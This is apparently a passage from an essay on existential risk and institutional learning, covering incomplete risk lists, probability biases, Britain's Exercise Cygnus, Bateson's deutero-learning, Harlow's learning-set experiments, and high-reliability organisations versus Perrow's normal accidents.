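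Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. The lists also had little overlap with the risks staff had already identified from real incidents, interviews and board meetings.

Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Suppose the two lists had 30 risks in common. The longer list would include 30 of the 61 risks on the shorter one, or about half. If it included the same share of all risks, there would be about 146 in total. The two lists together contain 103, so about 43 would be missing from both. This assumes that the groups searched independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. But both groups had the same facilitators, and a risk that one group finds hard to imagine is probably hard for the other too, so the number missing is likely to be higher.

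People also underestimate how much is missing from a list. In a study described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*, hospitality managers used a diagram to estimate the probabilities of different causes of a problem. The researchers had removed six of the twelve causes from one branch. The managers should have moved the probability of those six causes to "all other", but they moved very little of it. Similarly, when a list of extinction risks looks complete, the people who compiled it can underestimate how much it leaves out.

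### How detail distorts probability

Imagined failures can also seem more likely than they are. Adding a detail to a scenario can make it easier to picture but never more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The typical estimate was 0.14 percent for the first and 0.47 percent for the second, although every case of the second is also a case of the first.

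A related error is that people judge a possibility more likely when it is split into parts. In an experiment by Tversky and Derek Koehler, students estimated that 32 percent of American deaths had unnatural causes, when the true figure was about 8 percent. Other students gave separate estimates for accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes, which added up to 53 percent.

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same problem among experts. He and Richard Ned Lebow asked specialists how likely the Cuban missile crisis had been to end more violently than it did. Those who first broke this outcome into specific possibilities gave it higher probabilities than those who judged it as a whole. In later work on scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, Tetlock found that the experts most open to different views inflated their estimates the most. They saw some merit in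 every scenario, so their probabilities added up to well over 100 percent.

This matters a great deal for extinction, because the probabilities are small and the possible paths are many. Dividing a danger into alternative paths can make it look larger. Someone who imagines ten separate paths and gives each a 1 percent chance has put the total risk at nearly 10 percent, perhaps without ever believing that figure. Dividing a single path into steps can make the danger look smaller. If the path requires ten steps and someone gives each an 80 percent chance, the path as a whole gets only 11 percent.

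However, *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) cites the suggestion that experts may judge a complex question more accurately when they break it into smaller ones. The two findings are compatible if people estimate the total risk first, then the separate paths, and try to explain any difference. They should also describe the ways things could go well in as much detail as the disasters, and make sure that all the probabilities add up to 100 percent. Inflated probabilities do less harm when the aim is to find weaknesses in a plan, because even an unlikely scenario can reveal a missing safeguard.

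### What Britain did after Exercise Cygnus

About 950 people from the British government, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. The scenario was a severe influenza pandemic that could infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons and raised particular doubts about whether care homes and other social care services could cope.

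The Covid-19 pandemic reached Britain a little over three years later. The official inquiry heard that only eight of the 22 lessons were complete in June 2020. Officials had paused much of the work in 2018 and 2019, partly because the government needed staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, so the public could not press for faster progress.

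After the exercise, officials drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and this became a basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But the design of the exercise limited what anyone could learn from it. The scenario began in the seventh week, when the virus had already spread widely, so the players did not have to decide whether to stop it from spreading. They did not test mass contact tracing or a national lockdown, which became central questions in 2020.

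Beard and Hobson write that people often ask researchers which global danger they should worry about most, as if survival depended on predicting the right one. British planners had focused on influenza, and the inquiry concluded in 2024 that they had prepared for the wrong pandemic. This was a failure to follow up as much as a failure of imagination, because they had already considered another kind. In February 2016 a smaller exercise called Alice dealt with an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and participants asked for more work on quarantine and on South Korea's experience of the disease.

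If officials had repeated Cygnus in 2018, they could have seen which problems recurred. An exercise allows a second attempt even when the real disaster would not, but only if someone corrects the problems in between.

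## Second-order learning and its need for survivable errors

A government that runs ten pandemic exercises can fix the problems each one reveals. It may also get better at learning from them, so that the tenth exercise reveals more problems than the first and officials fix them sooner. That would be second-order learning. It could be valuable against a danger nobody can practise on, because a general skill at learning might carry over to a problem the learner has never met.

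### Bateson's levels of learning

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson named second-order learning "deutero-learning" in a 1942 essay, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). He started from psychologists' finding that a person who memorises one list of nonsense syllables after another usually learns each new list faster than the last. To measure this, an experimenter can record how much of each list the person knows after a fixed number of attempts, say ten. If the figure is 30 percent for the first list, 45 percent for the second and 55 percent for the third, the rise from 30 to 55 is deutero-learning. Remembering the earlier syllables cannot explain the rise, since they don't help with a new list and may get in the way.

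The idea was older than the name. *Learning to learn* (2019) notes that psychologists had discussed it since at least the 1890s, under names such as "transfer of training".

Bateson was most interested in the habits of mind that learners pick up while learning something else. In a Pavlovian experiment, a dog hears a buzzer and then gets meat powder, whatever it does. In another experiment, a dog gets food only if it lifts its leg. Each dog learns a particular response, but it may also come to expect later situations to work the same way. Bateson thought that a person whose life resembled the first dog's experiment could become a fatalist.

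In a later essay he arranged learning into levels:

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero learning | Nothing, because the response is fixed | A worker hears the factory whistle and knows it is noon |
| Learning I | The choice the learner makes from the same options | A dog starts to salivate at a buzzer |
| Learning II | The options the learner considers, or the kind of situation it expects | An animal that has seen the right answer switch many times adjusts faster to each new switch |
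| Learning III | The habits formed through Learning II | A patient in psychotherapy changes a lifelong way of dealing with other people |
| Learning IV | The process of Learning III | Probably no adult creature does this, though evolution has produced a species that can reach Learning III |

An error in first-order learning (Bateson's Learning I) can be a success in second-order learning (Learning II). If a rat investigates a strange object and gets a shock, it learns to avoid that object, but it does not stop investigating strange objects. Bateson pointed out that the purpose of exploring is to find out which things are dangerous, so the shock is a success for the rat's habit of exploration, provided the rat survives it.

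Second-order learning can also require many errors. Bateson describes trainers who rewarded a porpoise only when it did something it had not done in earlier sessions. For fourteen sessions it mostly repeated whatever had last earned a fish. Being wrong upset it so much that the trainers often had to break their own rules and give it fish it had not earned. In the fifteenth session it performed eight conspicuous behaviours, four of which nobody had seen in that species before. The porpoise had grasped the general rule, but it needed the trainers' leniency and fourteen sessions of mistakes it could survive.

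### The first choice stays a guess

In 1949, Harry Harlow published the best-known experiments on learning to learn. A monkey chose between two objects, one of which covered some food. It had a few more tries with the same pair, and then Harlow replaced both objects and the monkey had to start again.

Medin (1972) reviews the results in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*. Over the first eight problems, the monkeys chose correctly on the second try 52 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. Over the last 112 of the 344 problems, they did so more than 90 percent of the time, so one look under an object had become enough for them to learn where the food was.

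But the first try did not improve. Nothing about two new objects showed which one covered the food, so even the most experienced monkey had to guess. If a wrong choice had been fatal, an untrained monkey would have had about a 26 percent chance of surviving the first two tries (0.5 × 0.52), and a trained one about 45 percent (0.5 × 0.9). Training of this kind could raise the chance to 50 percent at most. Second-order learning can cut a long series of errors to one, which is a great improvement for most purposes, but the remaining error may still be fatal.

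Monkeys could do better than chance on the first try if an object's familiarity reliably showed whether it was the right choice. In a 1963 experiment, Harlow and two colleagues left some objects in the monkeys' home cages before testing. For one group the familiar object was always the right choice, and for another it was always wrong. Both groups soon beat chance on the first try. For a third group, familiar objects were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. These monkeys did no better on the first try than monkeys that had never seen the objects, and they did worse on later tries. Like the learners in the formal models with traps, the monkeys needed information relevant to the choice.

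The amount of practice also mattered less than its variety. In one study Medin describes, monkeys had 2,000 trials on six problems, and afterwards learned new problems no better than monkeys with no such training. In another, monkeys saw seven repeated problems and three new ones each day. When the answers to the repeated problems stayed the same, the monkeys soon solved those problems perfectly on the first try. But when every problem was new, they did worse than monkeys that had practised only on new problems. An agency that keeps dealing with the same few accidents may therefore become very good at handling them without getting much better at learning.

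Medin doubts that Harlow's monkeys had worked out an abstract method. He thinks they may have generalised from one problem to the next based on the rewards they expected. So we shouldn't assume that a learner that is getting faster has understood something that will hold in very different conditions. The psychologist Roger Thomas (2012), in *Learning set formation and conceptualization*, quotes Harlow's own definition as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters". That definition doesn't cover extinction, which no learner encounters frequently.

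### Burton's argument about third-order learning

Burton argues that existential risk rules out second-order learning as well as first-order learning. People form habits of learning by solving many particular problems through trial and error. Nobody can learn about existential catastrophes this way, so nobody can form the habits that would help to avoid one. People have to get the benefits of second-order learning without the errors that normally produce it, which Burton calls "effectively, a problem of third-order learning". His proposal to search myths and fiction is one attempt to solve it.

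As it stands, the argument sets too strict a requirement for second-order learning. Harlow's monkeys had never seen the objects in their 344th problem, but the earlier 343 problems had prepared them for it. A habit applies to a class of problems, so a learner can form it on problems where errors are survivable and then use it on one where they are not. Suppose that a chemist has spoiled several batches by misreading labels and now asks a colleague to check every label. The habit will work just as well on the day when a misread label would blow up the building, because only the consequences of the mistake are worse.

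Bateson also argued that people acquire such habits from other people's example and tone of voice, and from their language and culture, not only from repeated experience. He compared the idea that repeated experience is the only way to thinking that the only way to roast a pig is to burn the house down. Most people who look before crossing a road have never been hit by a car. Bateson described Balinese culture as resting on habits of careful ritual and courtesy that guard against an ever-present but indefinite danger. That is a sweeping claim about more than a million people, but it shows that he thought parents could teach caution about dangers their children had not experienced.

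Burton has a point. Children learn to look before crossing because other people were hit by cars, but we have no earlier human extinction to learn from. For that danger, people can pass on only a general habit of caution learned from other dangers.

Burton himself accepts part of this. He expects people to use abstract reasoning and other abilities they owe to a long history of second-order learning, but he asks them to be wary of the habits that come with those abilities. So the question is whether habits formed on survivable problems suit one where failure cannot be survived.

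His "third-order learning" also differs from Bateson's Learning III, which means changing habits that second-order learning has already produced. People may need Learning III too. The habit of trying things and fixing what breaks has served them well with most technologies, but they would have to suspend it for the few trials they might not survive. Bateson thought such changes were difficult and rare because habits tend to confirm themselves, as when a magician whose spell fails does not give up magic.

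According to Bateson, therapists can help patients change by showing them contradictions in their own assumptions. Anyone who relies on fixing failures afterwards can find such a contradiction without a disaster, since the method can't work for a failure that leaves nobody to fix it. But accepting this is much easier than changing how a laboratory or a ministry works.

### Whether the terminal problem belongs to the class

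Second-order learning helps only if the learner is right about what kind of situation it is in. Bateson warned that it can otherwise make things worse. He cites experiments in which researchers trained an animal to tell a circle from an ellipse, then made the shapes more and more alike until they were indistinguishable. The trained animal became severely disturbed, while an untrained animal that had to guess from the start did not. The trained animal still took the harness and the smell of the laboratory as signs that it should look for a difference, even though it could now only guess.

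People can make a similar mistake with a danger that resembles familiar ones. Some wilderness guides recommend testing an unknown plant by touching it to the lips, then chewing a tiny piece, then swallowing a little and waiting several hours before eating more. This works for many poisonous plants because they burn or taste bitter, but it doesn't work for the death cap mushroom. People who have eaten it say it tastes pleasant, and the first symptoms usually take at least six hours to appear, so a careful forager could try a crumb, feel fine and then cook a fatal meal.

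The habit fails because it relies on an early warning that the death cap does not give. A forager who eats a wild mushroom only after an expert has identified it is much safer, because that rule does not depend on how the poison behaves. With larger dangers too, habits of preparation, such as having a second team repeat a calculation, will probably carry over to a terminal problem better than habits of response, such as watching for the first casualties. Preparation can still fail if both teams share a false belief.

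### Double-loop learning

Organisations also form habits of learning. In *Organizational Learning* (1978), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop learning, in which people correct an error but keep the goals and rules that led to it, from double-loop learning, in which they also change the goals or rules. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever a room falls below a set temperature. A double-loop learner would also ask whether the set temperature was right.

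Suppose a valve leaks at a chemical plant. Replacing the valve is single-loop learning. If the managers find that the plant runs valves until they fail because the company rewards uninterrupted production, and change the reward, that is double-loop learning. They may still have learned only about valves and bonuses, whereas deutero-learning would help them handle the next problem better, whatever it is. For example, they might notice that their last ten investigations all stopped at the broken part, and start requiring investigators to ask who decided to keep using it.

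Argyris and Schön borrowed Bateson's term "deutero-learning", but used it for deliberately examining how one has learned in the past. Bateson meant a mostly unconscious process, which can also teach bad habits. For example, when a company punishes everyone who reports a fault, its staff learn to keep quiet.

### Training for errors nobody can afford

In 1984 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did hazardous work with few accidents. Its leading members were the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, they looked at nuclear power stations, electricity networks, air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, and their work introduced researchers to the idea of the high-reliability organisation.

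Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe flight operations on an aircraft carrier as too complex for anyone on board to know every task needed to fly the planes safely. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but daily work is flexible. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck must stop operations on seeing a danger, without asking permission, and will not be punished for a false alarm. Crews also change constantly, so training never ends, and experienced sailors have to keep explaining the work to newcomers.

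Much of this knowledge is habit. Rochlin and colleagues were struck by how far the crew took unusual rules for granted, "almost unconsciously". Bateson preferred an automatic habit of looking before crossing the street to an anxious effort to remember to look, but he also explained that habits are rigid because people save effort by not re-examining them each time.

*Organizing for Reliability* illustrates the danger with a story about a gun drill in which one soldier did something nobody could explain, until a veteran of the First World War recognised the action as holding the horses. The book's source for the story is Jan Harold Brunvand, known for collecting urban legends, so it may not be true. But the book suggests that high-reliability organisations probably have obsolete procedures like this too.

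The psychologist Karl Weick argued in 1987 that such organisations cannot depend on trial and error, because they can't contain the effects of their errors. They have to rely instead on imagination, other people's experience, stories and simulations. La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) described how air traffic controllers change how they work as traffic builds up. Colleagues gather behind a busy controller to watch for conflicts he or she might miss, and rank matters less than who has spotted the problem.

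These organisations also arrange their work to leave a wide margin between an error and a disaster. Air traffic controllers must usually keep aircraft several miles apart. If two aircraft pass within four miles of each other when the rule is five, supervisors can investigate the controller's error even though the aircraft were not close to colliding. Trainee controllers handle real traffic beside an instructor who can take over. On an aircraft carrier, pilots open the throttle when they touch the deck so that the aircraft can take off again if its hook misses the arresting wires. Officers on deck grade every landing, including the safe ones.

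Controllers and pilots get plenty of trial and error, but the errors are small ones that they have defined in advance. This is probably the most useful lesson for a danger that cannot be survived. This method requires somebody to know where the danger begins, or at least what distance from it is safe. Controllers know how far an aircraft can travel in a minute, but nobody has comparable knowledge about, for example, how many changes separate an ordinary virus from one that could end civilisation.

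The organisations also learned much of their skill from disasters. Flight Safety Australia reports that 776 American naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954, more than two a day, compared with seven in 2015. Better aircraft and ships explain part of the fall, and the totals are not adjusted for how much the Navy flew. But the Navy could learn from those losses because it survived all of them. Rochlin and colleagues write that today's flight operations are as much a product of their history as of their design.

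### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that training and good habits could not make some systems safe enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he described systems that are both complex, so that failures combine in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to step in. He called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because, he argued, they are bound to happen eventually.

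Perrow also saw a dilemma in how to run them, because an organisation cannot easily give the people on the spot freedom to act while also requiring them to follow a central plan. They need that freedom to work out what is happening when failures combine unexpectedly, but when failures spread fast, everyone needs to follow the plan without delay.

The Berkeley group replies that some organisations seem to combine the two ways of working. An aircraft carrier's crew follows the hierarchy in routine work, defers to whoever has the relevant skill when the pace rises, and practises set responses for emergencies. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can combine the two, but a weaker answer to the claim that accidents are inevitable, because an organisation with a good record may not have had its accident yet.

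It is also unclear how far carriers and air traffic control test Perrow's theory. A carrier in peacetime can stop launching aircraft if something looks wrong, and controllers can hold aircraft on the ground, but an operator in the middle of a reactor accident may not have that slack. A ship can also be excellent at landing aircraft but mediocre at navigation, and according to *Organizing for Reliability*, the original studies covered parts of larger organisations, such as flight operations, that did not necessarily represent the whole.

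Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) consider Perrow's conclusions too pessimistic and those of the high-reliability researchers too optimistic. They also object that people in this debate confuse reliability with safety. A missile that always launches on command is reliable, but it is not safe if the command follows a false alarm. Scott Sagan checked both theories against American nuclear records and reached conclusions closer to Perrow's.

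Perrow's argument is most serious for accidents that cannot be survived. If accidents in a system are rare but inevitable, an organisation that has learned how to learn can make them rarer and recover from each one faster. That is very valuable when an accident destroys an aircraft, or even a reactor. When recovery from even one accident would be impossible, Perrow's own remedy of redesigning or abandoning such systems makes more sense.

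### Evidence that an institution has learned to learn

A falling accident rate is not enough to show second-order learning, because first-order learning also produces one. The Navy could have gone from 776 lost aircraft to seven by correcting one fault after another, at the same speed throughout. Bateson's definition suggests looking instead at how quickly the Navy learned to handle each new problem safely. If it introduced a series of new aircraft types and each reached a low accident rate after fewer crashes than the one before, that would be evidence of second-order learning. Researchers would have to allow for new types that were easier to fly.

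Another sign is how often an institution repeats a mistake. Harlow looked at performance on the second try, and investigators could similarly list many kinds of incident and check whether each happened again after the first report. Britain's slow follow-up to Exercise Cygnus would count against it on this test.

These measures show how well an institution does after one error, but a terminal danger requires success at the first attempt. Harlow's monkeys could not improve their first choice because they had no information about it. Institutions usually have some information, and an outside group could test whether they use it. The group could give an agency a series of unfamiliar problems, each with warning signs that a careful person could find, and score only its first response to each. If the scores rose over the series, even though no two problems were alike, the agency would be getting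 better at acting before the first failure.

The staff would need to be unaware of the test at least some of the time. Bateson observed that people watching *Hamlet* do not telephone the police, because they know from the curtain and the playbill that it is a play. Staff can likewise recognize an exercise from its timetable and briefing, so they may learn to behave well only in exercises. Surprise tests avoid this problem but can cause real harm if someone mistakes a simulated attack for a real one.

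By the 3/n rule, an agency that responded safely to all of 30 such problems could still fail as often as one time in ten, and that limit holds only if the terminal problem resembles the ones in the test. The test writers can include only dangers they have thought of, so the agency could pass every test and still meet a danger that gives none of the warnings it has learned to look for.

Another useful test would be whether an institution can drop a habit that has always worked. Examiners could change the conditions so that a trusted procedure became dangerous, then time how long the staff took to stop using it. Harlow's successors ran a similar test on monkeys by switching which object covered the food. An institution that gives up a successful procedure only after an accident has not yet learned what it would need to avoid a disaster it could not survive, however few accidents it has had.
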